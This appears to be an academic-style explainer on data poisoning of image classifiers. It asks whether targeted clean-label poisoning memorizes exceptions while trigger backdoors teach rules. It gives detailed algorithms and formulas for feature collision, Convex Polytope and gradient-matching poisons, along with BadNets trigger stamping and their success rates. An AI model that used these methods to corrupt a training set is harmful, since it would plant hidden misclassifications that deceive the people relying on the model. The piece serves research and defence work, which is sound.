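# Targeted poisoning and trigger backdoors: memorized exceptions or learned rules?

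## The two attacks, and what it means to memorize an exception

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model err. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Early attacks mostly tried to ruin a model's overall accuracy, which anyone who measures accuracy will notice. Two later kinds of attack leave overall accuracy almost intact. Targeted poisoning makes the trained model misclassify one chosen input. A trigger backdoor makes it misclassify any input that carries a chosen pattern. Whether the first attack makes the model memorize an exception and the second teaches it a rule depends a good deal on what "memorize" means.

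Both attacks need only a little control over the training data, which is often easy to get. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that developers build large datasets by collecting material from anonymous sources on the web, so an attacker can put doctored files online and wait for a bot to collect them.

### Classifiers, boundaries and features

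A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a company wants one that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It collects thousands of labeled photographs, called the training data, and runs a training algorithm that adjusts the weights of a neural network until the network's outputs match the labels. The company then measures accuracy on test data, which are photographs not used in training.

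The network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers (the activations) into new ones. In the last layer before the output, the activations encode something closer to fur, muzzles and ears than to individual pixels. Each photograph's activations in this layer are a list of numbers that defines a point in a many-dimensional space, called feature space. Two photographs of similar cats usually lie close together there even when their pixels differ a lot. The output layer divides this space into a "cat" side and a "dog" side, and the surface between them is the decision boundary.

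Poisoning changes where a classifier's decision boundary runs, or where the points lie relative to it. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) draw the targeted attack as a boundary with a small region around a single image of a dog, so that the classifier mistakes this dog for a parrot but gets nearly everything else right.

### Targeted poisoning

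In the cat-and-dog case, the attacker picks a photograph of a particular grey cat, called the target, and wants the trained model to label it a dog. The attacker never alters the target, so the attack can be used even where tampering with the input is impossible. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to discard a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, but it can send its own emails to the people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data.

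An attacker who controls the labels can simply add a copy of the grey cat to the training data with the label "dog". This usually works because networks fit their training data closely, and NIST lists such label flipping as an effective form of the attack. But often somebody else assigns the labels, and a human reviewer would spot a cat marked as a dog. Most research has therefore gone into clean-label attacks, in which the poisons (the training examples that the attacker adds or alters) have labels that a human inspector would accept. The attacker takes real photographs of dogs (the base class), changes their pixels slightly, and submits them as dogs. One method, feature collision, gives such a poison nearly the same internal features as the target. Another, gradient matching, alters the poisons so that training on them changes the network's weights in the same direction as training on a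 mislabelled copy of the target would.

In these clean-label attacks, the target is normally absent from the training data. Shafahi and colleagues deleted test images that duplicated training images, because the attack would be trivial if the attacker could use the same image in both training and testing.

### Trigger backdoors

The standard trigger backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker chooses a pattern, called the trigger, such as a small white square. The attacker then copies some randomly chosen training images, stamps the square in a corner of each copy, labels the copies "dog" regardless of what they show, and adds them to the training data. After training, the attacker stamps the same square on any new photograph they want the model to classify as a dog. The attack therefore requires changing both the training data and the input.

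Gu and colleagues first imagined two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a third component that chooses between their outputs. An attacker can't add networks to an architecture someone else has specified, so the open question was whether stamped training data would make one ordinary network perform all three functions.

The first BadNets experiments used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested 90 versions of the attack, one for each way of turning one digit into another. Across these versions, the network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of test images stamped with the trigger, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a further variant, the attacker's label was the true digit plus one, so that a stamped 3 should be classified as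 a 4 and a stamped 7 as an 8. The network gave the attacker's label for more than 99% of stamped images. The trigger alone does not determine the label in this variant, so the network still has to recognize the digit under the stamp.

They then attacked a traffic-sign classifier. With a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, the network classified over 90% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. Some neurons in the network's last convolutional layer were active only when the image contained the trigger.

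In *BadNets* the attacker also runs the training, and Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings to make the attack work in some of the digit experiments. Much later work assumes an attacker who can alter only the training data, but the method has barely changed. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) stamps a 3×3-pixel white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, relabels them all as one class, and then stamps test images from the other classes. Clean labels do not distinguish targeted poisoning from backdoors, because backdoors can be clean-label too. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) classes a backdoor as dirty-label or clean-label according to whether the attacker changes the labels of the stamped images.

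Papers on both attacks report an attack success rate, but they define it differently. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label, which can be measured on a single trained model. For targeted poisoning, it is the share of attempts that succeed, where each attempt has its own target and poisons. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) averaged over 100 such attempts, choosing the target and base images at random for each.

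### A score for memorization

We usually speak of memorizing a fact when it doesn't follow from anything else. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the contrast with English verbs. A learner has to store "went" as the past tense of "go", as if in a look-up table, but can form "kicked" from a rule that also covers unfamiliar verbs. "Sang" and "rang" fall in between, because they break the general rule but share a small pattern of their own.

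*Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found no generally accepted technical definition of "memorization", and noted that many papers use the word as a synonym for "fitting". In that sense, a network that has fitted its poisons has memorized them, whatever else it has done, so asking whether it memorized them tells us nothing more about what it learned.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition that does separate cases. Let S be a training set, A a training algorithm, and h the model that A produces. For training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorization score is

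mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i]

Feldman's memorization score for a training example is the probability that the model gives the example its label when trained with it, minus the same probability when trained without it. These probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the random initial weights. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

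Some invented numbers show how this works. All four rows describe training images in the cat-and-dog case.

| Training image (invented figures) | Gets its label when included | Gets its label when left out | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary dog, labelled "dog" | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Cat mislabelled "dog" | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Cat with a white square, labelled "dog", one of 500 such stamped images | 99% | 97% | 0.02 |
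| Cat mislabelled "dog", one of ten identical copies | 98% | 95% | 0.03 |

The mislabelled cat is a memorized exception in the plainest sense: nothing else in the data would lead a model to call it a dog. The stamped cat has an equally wrong label, yet its score is about that of the ordinary dog, because the other 499 stamped images already lead the model to answer "dog". (The last row is a trap, of which more below.)

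Feldman argues that training algorithms fit the mislabelled cat because real data contain many rare varieties, some of which appear only once in a training set. From one example, no algorithm can tell a rare but genuine variety from a labelling mistake. An algorithm that did not memorize one-off examples would lose accuracy on the genuine ones, so algorithms tuned for accuracy memorize them all, including the mistakes. But if the training set also holds hundreds of near-identical cats with the right label, the correct answer follows from the rest of the data, and fitting the wrong one can do harm.

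Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 images. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated it with thousands of models, each trained on a random 70% of the data. For every example, the paper compared the models trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or higher. Memorization in this sense is a normal part of training, so an attacker who relies on it doesn't need the network to have an unusual weakness.

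### Rules and the held-out test

A rule here means behaviour that extends to unseen cases sharing some property, such as having a cat's ears or a white square in the corner. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) formalizes such properties as features, where a feature is any function that assigns each image a 1 or a 0, and a trigger corresponds to the feature that is 1 exactly when the trigger is present.

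The second term of Feldman's score provides a test for rules. In this held-out test, we leave one stamped cat out of training, keep the other stamped images, and check whether the model still calls that cat a dog. Jiang and colleagues based their consistency score on the same idea. It is the accuracy on an example left out of training, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Khaddaj and colleagues adapted the idea to backdoors, asking how the output on a left-out example with the trigger changes as the number of other triggered examples in the training set grows.

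The last row of the table shows how the test can mislead. If an attacker submits the same mislabelled cat ten times, leaving out one copy changes almost nothing, because nine remain. The score is low and the left-out copy passes the held-out test, even though the model may have memorized only that one photograph. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found that although a small language model could reproduce a text almost word for word, near-duplicates sharply lowered the text's score. They saw similar patterns in image classification. A low score and a passed held-out test are therefore evidence of a learned rule only when the poisons have little in common apart from the trigger, as when an attacker stamps the trigger on randomly chosen images.

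### What "memorizing the target" can mean

Feldman's score compares training runs that include an example with runs that leave it out, so it applies only to examples in the training set, such as the poisons. No run includes the grey cat, which is the target, so "the network memorized the target" has no meaning under this definition.

Feldman and Zhang supply the missing piece, which they call influence. For a training example i and any input x with any label y,

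infl(A, S, i, (x, y)) = Pr[h(x) = y, training on S] − Pr[h(x) = y, training on S without example i]

When (x, y) is the training example itself, the formula gives the memorization score. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes memorization as self-influence and contrasts it with cross-influence, the effect of one example on another. The label y doesn't have to be correct. If x is the grey cat and y is "dog", the formula measures how much a single poison raises the chance of the attacker's result.

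When the attacker uses many poisons, say fifty, leaving out one may change little, for the same reason as with the ten identical cats. It makes more sense to leave out all fifty together. If the model calls the grey cat a dog in 80% of runs with the poisons and in 1% of runs without them (again invented figures), their joint influence on the target is 0.79.

This kind of influence also occurs without an attacker. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of a training image and a test image in which memorizing the training image raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. The pairs involved 1,462 different test images, and for 1,298 of these, only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Memorizing an example therefore commonly changes the model's answer on a similar-looking image too. A targeted attack resembles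 this, except that the poison need not look like the target to a person.

"The network memorized the target" could therefore mean either of two things. It may mean that the network memorized the poisons, and that its prediction on the target changed because the target is close to them in feature space. Or it may be a claim about coverage, the set of inputs whose prediction the attack changes, and mean that this set contains the target and almost nothing else. One claim can be true without the other. A poison that looks like a dog, is labeled "dog", and would have been classified as a dog anyway has a memorization score near zero, yet a set of such poisons might still flip the target.

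### Three views of how the attacks are related

One view is that the attacks differ in kind, because targeted poisoning plants an exception while a trigger backdoor teaches a rule. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) come close to this view in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. They write that backdoor training induces a strong correlation between trigger and label, but they don't expect an attack built for specific test inputs to work on others, even in the same class. A second view is that both attacks are memorization. Its main theoretical support comes from *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, in which Manoj and Blum (2021) link a learning problem's vulnerability to backdoors with the learner's capacity to memorize irrelevant data on top of the ordinary task. A third view is that the attacks are the same kind of thing but differ in how many inputs they cover. Schwarzschild and colleagues call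 the difference between one target and many "not essential", because an attacker could design a triggerless attack for a whole collection of images. They put more weight on a different distinction, which is that a backdoor attacker also alters the test input.

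## The case that targeted poisoning memorizes an exception: feature collision

The exception view exactly fits one attack, which adds the grey cat itself to the training data with the label "dog". Shafahi and colleagues attribute this attack's success to overfitting, since nothing else in the data supports that label.

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) measured the strength of this effect in *Truth Serum*, a study of whether poisoning can expose private training data. For each of 250 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they added up to 16 copies to the training data, all with the same wrong label. Without these copies, the networks assigned at least 99.98% confidence to the correct class for one picture of a ship. With 16 mislabelled copies, that confidence fell to between 0% and 2.4%, or between 0.4% and 28.5% if the training data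 also contained the correctly labelled original. The effect depended on the copies sharing a wrong label. When four copies had four different wrong labels, the networks spread their confidence almost evenly between the classes.

In this attack the target is also a training example, so Feldman's score applies to it directly. A single mislabelled copy would score close to 1, and memorizing the poison is the same as misclassifying the target. In clean-label attacks the target stays out of the training data, so these are separate events, and it is much less obvious that the attacks work by memorizing an exception.

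Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, think something similar happens anyway. They compare targeted poisoning with their own backdoor, whose trigger is an attribute such as a purple hairstyle. They argue that targeted poisoning works because neural networks are over-parameterized, with more adjustable weights than they need to fit their training data. The decision surface can therefore have "sophisticated structures" near the samples the attacker has chosen. They argue that a trigger works differently, because the network learns a pattern from the data and the attacker then adds that pattern to test images. They didn't test this explanation, but the experiments on feature collision, the first widely studied clean-label attack on neural networks, provide a way to check it.

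### How to make two images collide

Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image b, say a photograph of a dog, and the target t, the grey cat. They write f(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces in the layer before the output. The poison is the image x that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is the squared distance between x and the target in feature space, which is small when the network computes nearly the same features for both. The second term is the squared distance between x and the dog photograph in pixels, which is small when x still looks like that dog. The coefficient β sets the weight on the second term. A larger β makes the poison look more like the dog photograph, but its features match the target's less closely.

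Both terms can be small at once because f is so nonlinear that pixel changes too slight for a person to notice can move an image far in feature space. The attacker needs to know the network that computes f to find such changes.

The algorithm begins with x = b and repeats two steps. The forward step ignores the dog and moves x a little way towards the target in feature space, by gradient descent with step size λ:

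x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

The backward step then pulls the result back towards the dog photograph:

new x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

This is a weighted average of two images. If λβ were 0.25, every pixel of the new image would be 80% x̂ and 20% the original dog image. In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They chose 3 because no two training images were closer together than that.

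A human reviewer correctly labels the finished poison "dog". A network that has not trained on the poison would classify it as a cat, because it computes the same features for the poison as for the grey cat. The "dog" label is therefore an exception to what the network has learned.

### The margin condition

Training on the poison puts it on the dog side of the decision boundary. The target ends up there too if its distance from the poison in feature space is less than the poison's margin, which is the poison's distance from the boundary after training. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) state this condition in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*.

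Suppose, for simplicity, that feature space has one dimension and that after training the boundary is at 8, with cats to the left and dogs to the right. The poison is at 10, so its margin is 2. The target is at 9.5, which is only 0.5 from the poison, so it must also be on the dog side and has changed class. The same argument works in 2,048 dimensions, because the margin is the shortest distance to the boundary in any direction and no shorter step can cross it.

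If the boundary had been at 9.8 instead, the poison's margin would be only 0.2, and the network would fit the poison but still classify the target as a cat. Zhu, Huang and colleagues illustrate a similar case in two dimensions, where the poisons are the closest training points to the target and a linear classifier still classifies the target correctly. The attacker controls how close the poison is to the target but not the margin, which depends on the training run and the rest of the data.

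Any unmodified photograph within 2 units of the poison gets the label "dog", whether or not it is the target. The attack therefore affects few photographs only if hardly any besides the target lie within that distance.

### One poison against a frozen network

Shafahi and colleagues first tried the attack on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network someone else trained, freezes every layer except the last, and trains that layer on their own data. Companies often do this when they have few labelled examples. Freezing the layers helps the attacker because f never changes, so the collision survives training.

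The task was to tell dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, using features from the InceptionV3 network and 900 training images per class. For each of 1,099 test images, the researchers made a single poison targeting that image, added it to the training data and retrained the last layer from random weights. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. An earlier attack on the same task had succeeded 57% of the time.

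Test accuracy was 99.5% without poison. With poison, it fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst, a net loss of about two and four correct answers, respectively, on 1,099 images. The poison therefore seems to have affected very few ordinary dog and fish images, though a few other changes could have cancelled out in the net figure.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect success rate to spare capacity. The last layer has 2,048 weights and the training set has 1,801 examples, including the poison, so fitting every label is like solving 1,801 equations with 2,048 unknowns. They argue that a solution always exists as long as no two images are identical, and that the network is therefore certain to fit the poison. They also added cats as a third class and attacked 100 randomly chosen targets, again with 100% success.

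But the boundary rotated instead of developing an intricate structure around the target. The last layer is linear, so with two classes the boundary in feature space is flat and can't bend around one point. Compared with the boundary trained without poison, it turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first pass through the data. In pixel space the boundary may well be very intricate, but that intricacy comes from the frozen layers and was there before the attack. The over-parameterization that Zhu, Li and colleagues point to is real in this experiment, but it lets the boundary rotate rather than wrap around the target.

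This feature space has more dimensions than there are training images, so the boundary can turn in directions along which ordinary photographs hardly differ. That is probably why such a large rotation changes only a couple of answers.

Shafahi and colleagues warned that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning, and later tests support this. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran feature collision against transfer learning on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons per attack. The attack succeeded in 15% of 20 trials when each pixel could change by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, in 25% with a limit of 16, and in 35% with a limit of 22.

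The pixel limit alone doesn't explain the drop, since Shafahi and colleagues still had 100% success with a limit of 2. Two other differences probably matter. The training set had 50,000 images, which leaves the last layer far less spare capacity, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so the attacker has fewer pixels to change. Schwarzschild and colleagues had warned in 2020 about this kind of sensitivity to the test setup. The dog-and-fish result shows what one poison can do when the network is sure to fit it, but is a poor guide to how often the attack works elsewhere.

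### When the network can relearn its features

End-to-end training can change every layer, including the ones that compute the features. Shafahi and colleagues tested this setting with a small network for CIFAR-10. They started from weights trained on clean data, then trained all the layers for ten more passes through the data with the poison included.

The first experiment used a single poison, a frog image altered to collide with an airplane image. Before retraining, the two images overlapped in feature space. Retraining moved the poison back among the frogs, but the airplane stayed among the airplanes and the decision boundary hardly moved. The attack failed even though the network now classified the poison as a frog.

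According to Shafahi and colleagues, the collision had exploited imperfections in the network's early layers. Training on the poison with the label "frog" corrected those imperfections, so the network now computed frog-like features for the poison image, which does look like a frog. Training therefore separated the poison from the target after the attacker had brought them together. Cinà and colleagues state more generally that updating the feature extractor removes the collision and makes the attack fail.

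That is too strong, because Shafahi and colleagues found a way around it. They blended a faint copy of the target into every base image before making the poisons:

new b = γt + (1 − γ)b

With γ = 0.3, a pixel with brightness 200 in the target and 100 in the base becomes 130. The overlay is often hard to see, although it is more visible for some pairs of classes than for others. The attack used many poisons, each made from a different base image. With 50 poisons and an overlay of 30%, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog. Attacks succeeded more often with more poisons or a stronger overlay.

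These attacks moved the target in feature space, while the decision boundary turned by only fractions of a degree. To keep the bird with the other birds, the network would have had to learn features that separate it from all 50 poisons at once. It did not, because the poisons were made from 50 different dogs and each contained some of the bird's image. As training moved the poisons' representations towards those of the dogs, the bird's representation moved too.

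Shafahi and colleagues also removed one ingredient at a time from a successful attack on one airplane. The attack failed without the overlay, without the optimization that makes the features collide, and when all 50 poisons came from the same base image. They compare the last failure to adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images to make it robust to the alterations. In their explanation, fifty altered versions of one frog teach the network to recognize that frog despite the alterations, without moving the airplane in feature space.

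This is hard to explain on the exception view. If the attack only needed the network to store some odd examples, fifty versions of one frog should work about as well as fifty different frogs. Diversity matters because it leaves the target's appearance as the main thing the poisons have in common, apart from being frogs. The overlay therefore resembles a trigger, and the target is an image that contains the trigger at full strength. The comparison is limited, though, because the experiment did not test whether adding the same overlay to other images would change their labels too.

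*MetaPoison* (2020) calls the overlay critical to the end-to-end success of Shafahi and colleagues' attack. Its own poisons, made by a different method, also push the target's features across the boundary but without a feature collision, so a collision is only one way to move a target.

Some targets are easier to attack than others. Shafahi and colleagues picked the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly with the least confidence, and attacked each with 50 poison frogs. They succeeded 70% of the time, against 53% for randomly chosen airplanes. They attribute this to these airplanes lying far from the others in their class, which lets the network change its answer on them without losing much accuracy elsewhere. Later work on transfer learning found a much wider gap. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that feature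 collision succeeded on 28.4% of the targets that clean networks classified least consistently during training and on 1.2% of those classified most consistently.

### Surrounding the target

Another weakness of feature collision is that the attacker must know the victim's feature extractor, because a poison that collides with the target in one network's feature space may lie far from it in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues looked for a looser requirement that would still hold when the network changed, and called the resulting attack Convex Polytope.

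The idea is to surround the target with poisons instead of placing them on top of it. On a line, if one poison sits at 9 and another at 14, and the network puts both on the dog side of a single boundary, then everything between 9 and 14 is on the dog side too. In more dimensions, the region between the poisons is their convex polytope, the set of all weighted averages of their features. The target lies in it if

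f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + cₖf(pₖ)

for some weights c₁ to cₖ that are zero or positive and add up to 1. Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label gives the target that label as well.

The proof uses the fact that the region a linear classifier assigns to one class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its points. If the region contains the poisons, it therefore also contains any target inside their polytope. If the target lies outside the polytope, a flat surface can separate it from all the poisons, so some linear classifier labels the poisons as the attacker wants and the target differently.

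In practice the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, so the algorithm uses a set of substitute networks. It adjusts the poisons, within a limit on pixel changes, so that the target lies inside the polytope, or as near to it as possible, in every substitute's feature space. The weights on the poisons can differ from one substitute to the next, which makes the requirement looser than a collision.

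Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested feature collision and Convex Polytope on transfer learning, with five poisoned ships in a training set of about 500 images and 50 frogs as targets. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any of the eight network designs they attacked, while Convex Polytope succeeded close to half the time or more on most of them. Goldblum and colleagues note that the target often lies far from the polytope's centre, which makes the attack fail. Bullseye Polytope, a later attack, tries to place the target at the centre and succeeded in 95% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 trials that Han and colleagues ran.

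The proof covers only the last, linear layer. When Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained all the layers, surrounding the target in the last layer's feature space almost never worked. Surrounding it in the feature spaces of several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% on victims whose design was among the substitutes. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, a network whose design was not among them.

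The few attacks that succeeded using the last layer alone were mostly against smaller networks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger networks generalize well enough to distinguish the poisons from the target despite the collision. The pattern counts against over-parameterization as a full explanation of targeted poisoning, since more spare capacity should make it easier to build an odd structure near the target. The evidence is thin, because almost all of these attacks failed. But in transfer learning, where the network cannot relearn its features, larger networks tended to be more vulnerable.

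### What the network memorizes and what follows from it

Nobody computed memorization scores in the dog-and-fish experiment, but the reported results are enough to estimate them. Without the poison in the training data, the network would assign the poison to the target's class, because the poison has the target's features. With the poison included, the network classified every training example correctly in every run. The probability that the poison gets its own label is therefore near 0 without it in the training data and near 1 with it, so its memorization score is close to 1, and in feature space it is as much a memorized exception as a mislabelled cat.

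Unlike the poison, the target was never in the training data, so the network classifies it as it would any new photograph, by which side of the boundary it falls on. This is local generalization, in which the network treats an unfamiliar input like the training example next to it. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the network gave every target the attacker's label after training with the poison, and it got only about 0.5% of test images wrong when trained without one. A single poison therefore had an average influence of about 0.99 on its target.

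A defence against the attack provides more direct evidence that the poisons are exceptions in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed each training image whose label was not the most common one among its nearest neighbours in feature space. With 5,000 neighbours per image, this caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and removed only 0.6% of the clean images. Nearly all the poisons were labelled as one class but surrounded by images of another, such as an image labelled "frog" among airplanes.

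Han and colleagues had much less success with the same defence in 2026, when it found an average of 34 to 115 of the 500 feature-collision poisons, depending on the pixel limit. One difference is that Peri and colleagues used only sets of poisons that had already fooled an undefended network, while Han and colleagues also counted failed attacks. In the 2026 tests, a looser pixel limit raised both the number of poisons found and the attack's success rate, as one would expect if most of the poisons never got close enough to their targets to be exceptions.

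But memorizing a poison is not enough to change the target's label. In the end-to-end experiment with one frog, the network mislabelled the poison before training and labelled it correctly afterwards, but the airplane kept its class. The poison's memorization score would again be high, at least for training that starts from the same weights, but its influence on the target was close to zero. The difference from the dog-and-fish case is that the poison and the target were no longer neighbours after training.

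What the network memorized is less clear in the attacks with 50 poisons. The poisons all contain the same overlay, so each could have a low score for the same reason as the ten identical cats, even if the network didn't learn a rule. But the attacks' dependence on many different base images suggests that the network learned something about the overlay rather than just storing 50 separate exceptions.

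## Gradient matching: imitating a mislabelled copy of the target

An attacker needs a trained network to make a feature collision. A victim who trains from scratch starts from random weights and never uses that network. The victim's network develops its own features while training on the poisons, so it can learn to separate the poisons from the target, as the retrained network did with the single poisoned frog. *MetaPoison* tested feature-collision poisons made from dogs, with birds as targets, against networks trained from scratch, and none of the attacks succeeded, regardless of the number of poisons.

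The attacks that do work against models trained from scratch use poisons designed for their effect on training rather than for their closeness to the target.

### A problem with two levels

Suppose the attacker can alter P of the N training images by adding a small change Δᵢ to each image xᵢ. Write θ for the network's weights and ℓ(x, y; θ) for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives label y a low probability for image x. With t for the grey cat, the attacker wants to choose changes that minimize the attacker's loss,

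ℓ(t, "dog"; θ(Δ))

where θ(Δ) stands for the weights the victim ends up with, namely those that minimize the training loss

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

No pixel may change by more than a limit ε, and Δᵢ is zero for every image the attacker doesn't control. The poisons affect the attacker's loss only through a whole training run, so working out exactly how to change a poison's pixels would require differentiating through every step of that run, which is impractical for a deep network.

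To get around this, *MetaPoison* trains a network for only two more steps on data that include the poisons, measures the attacker's loss, and adjusts the poisons to lower it. It does this with 24 networks at different stages of training and restarts each one from new random weights when its training ends, so that the poisons don't depend on one particular network. Two steps were never enough to change the target's label in the average network, but the small effects added up over a full training run. This was the first clean-label attack to work against deep networks trained from scratch. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that it took as much computation as almost 9,000 passes through the training data.

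### Matching the gradient

Geiping and colleagues found a method that takes much less compute. They started from the crudest attack, which adds the grey cat to the training data with the label "dog". That attack works because lowering the victim's training loss also lowers its loss on this example, which is exactly the loss the attacker wants to lower.

A training example affects the weights only through its gradient. This is a list of numbers, one per weight, that describes how the loss on the example changes as each weight changes. In each step, training moves the weights against the average gradient of a batch of examples. Two sets of examples with the same average gradient therefore have the same effect on the weights, whatever the images look like. So the attacker doesn't need the mislabelled cat if some altered dogs can reproduce its gradient:

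∇ℓ(t, "dog"; θ) ≈ (1/P) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, "dog"; θ)

Ideally this would hold for all the weights θ that the network passes through during training. But gradients vary enormously in size between the start and the end of training, so Geiping and colleagues settled for matching their direction. If g is the gradient of the mislabelled target and p is the sum of the poisons' gradients, the attack minimizes

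B = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between g and p. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Poisoned images can together match a gradient that none of them matches alone. Suppose a network has only two weights, and the mislabelled cat has the gradient (1, 1), one poisoned dog has (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Each dog's gradient has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the cat's, and training on either dog alone would change only one weight. But the dogs' gradients add up to (1, 1), which has a cosine of exactly 1 with the cat's, so training on both dogs moves the weights just as training on the mislabelled cat would.

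The more poisons there are, the less closely each one's gradient has to match the target's. If n poison gradients have equal length, are at right angles to each other, and sum to a vector in the target gradient's direction, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with it. For 500 poisons that is about 0.045, so each poison gradient is almost at a right angle to the target's. No single poison has to look like the target to a person or have a similar effect on the weights.

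In practice, the attacker takes one network that has already been trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Choose P images from the base class, here dogs, and add random noise to each within the pixel limit.
2. Shift, crop or flip each poison at random, because the victim will probably do the same to the training images.
3. Compute B, and change the poisons' pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
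4. Pull any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 250 rounds.
6. Do all of this eight times from different random noise, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B.

Feature collision uses only the activations before the output layer, whereas B uses the weights of every layer. Matching the gradients' direction rather than their size also helped. When Geiping and colleagues minimized the squared distance between the gradients instead, the success rate in one test fell from 91% to 61%.

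### Does the match survive training?

The algorithm matches gradients only at the weights of the attacker's network. The victim's network starts from different weights and passes through many others during training. Proposition 1 of *Witches' Brew* gives a condition under which the attack would still work.

Write A for the attacker's loss, T for the training loss and γₖ for the angle between their gradients at step k. The proposition assumes that the victim trains by plain gradient descent with step size αₖ, and that the gradient of A changes at a limited rate as the weights move, with M as the limit. Then the attacker's loss falls at step k if, for some fixed β below 1,

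αₖM < β cos γₖ ‖∇A‖ / ‖∇T‖

(The printed proposition has the ratio of the two gradients upside down, but its proof has it this way round.) A step in any direction less than 90 degrees from steepest descent lowers the attacker's loss, provided it is short enough not to overshoot. If cos γₖ also stays above some fixed positive number from some step onwards, the gradient of A shrinks to zero, though strictly this also requires that the steps don't shrink too quickly. The victim then reaches a stationary point of the attacker's loss while minimizing only the training loss.

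The proposition does not guarantee that the network calls the cat a dog at a stationary point. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas real training uses random batches and momentum. Most importantly, γₖ is the angle to the gradient of the whole training loss, and the poisons may be 1% of the images, with thousands of correctly labelled cats among the rest. The proposition assumes that this angle stays below 90 degrees throughout training, but the attack does nothing to guarantee it. Geiping and colleagues call this their strongest assumption.

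Geiping and colleagues tested the assumption on a poisoned and a clean ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. They recorded the cosine between the gradient of the attacker's loss and the gradient of each training batch, averaged over each pass through the data. Early in training, the cosine was positive in both networks. It then became negative in the clean network, so ordinary training was making the attacker's label less likely, but it stayed positive to the end in the poisoned network. Geiping and colleagues consider the sign more important than the size, since many batches contain one poison or none. The measurement supports the assumption for that network, but it doesn't explain why poisons matched at one set of weights remain matched at others.

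### Success rates

In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 of the training images, or 1%. Geiping and colleagues randomly chose ten combinations of target and base images and trained eight networks from new random weights on each poisoned dataset. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target the attacker's label. They tested feature collision and Bullseye Polytope by running their own algorithm and changing only the quantity it minimizes.

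| Attack | ResNet-18, pixel limit 16 | Six-layer network, pixel limit 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 35% (pixel limit 16) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% | 79% |
| Feature collision | 1.25% | 52.5% |

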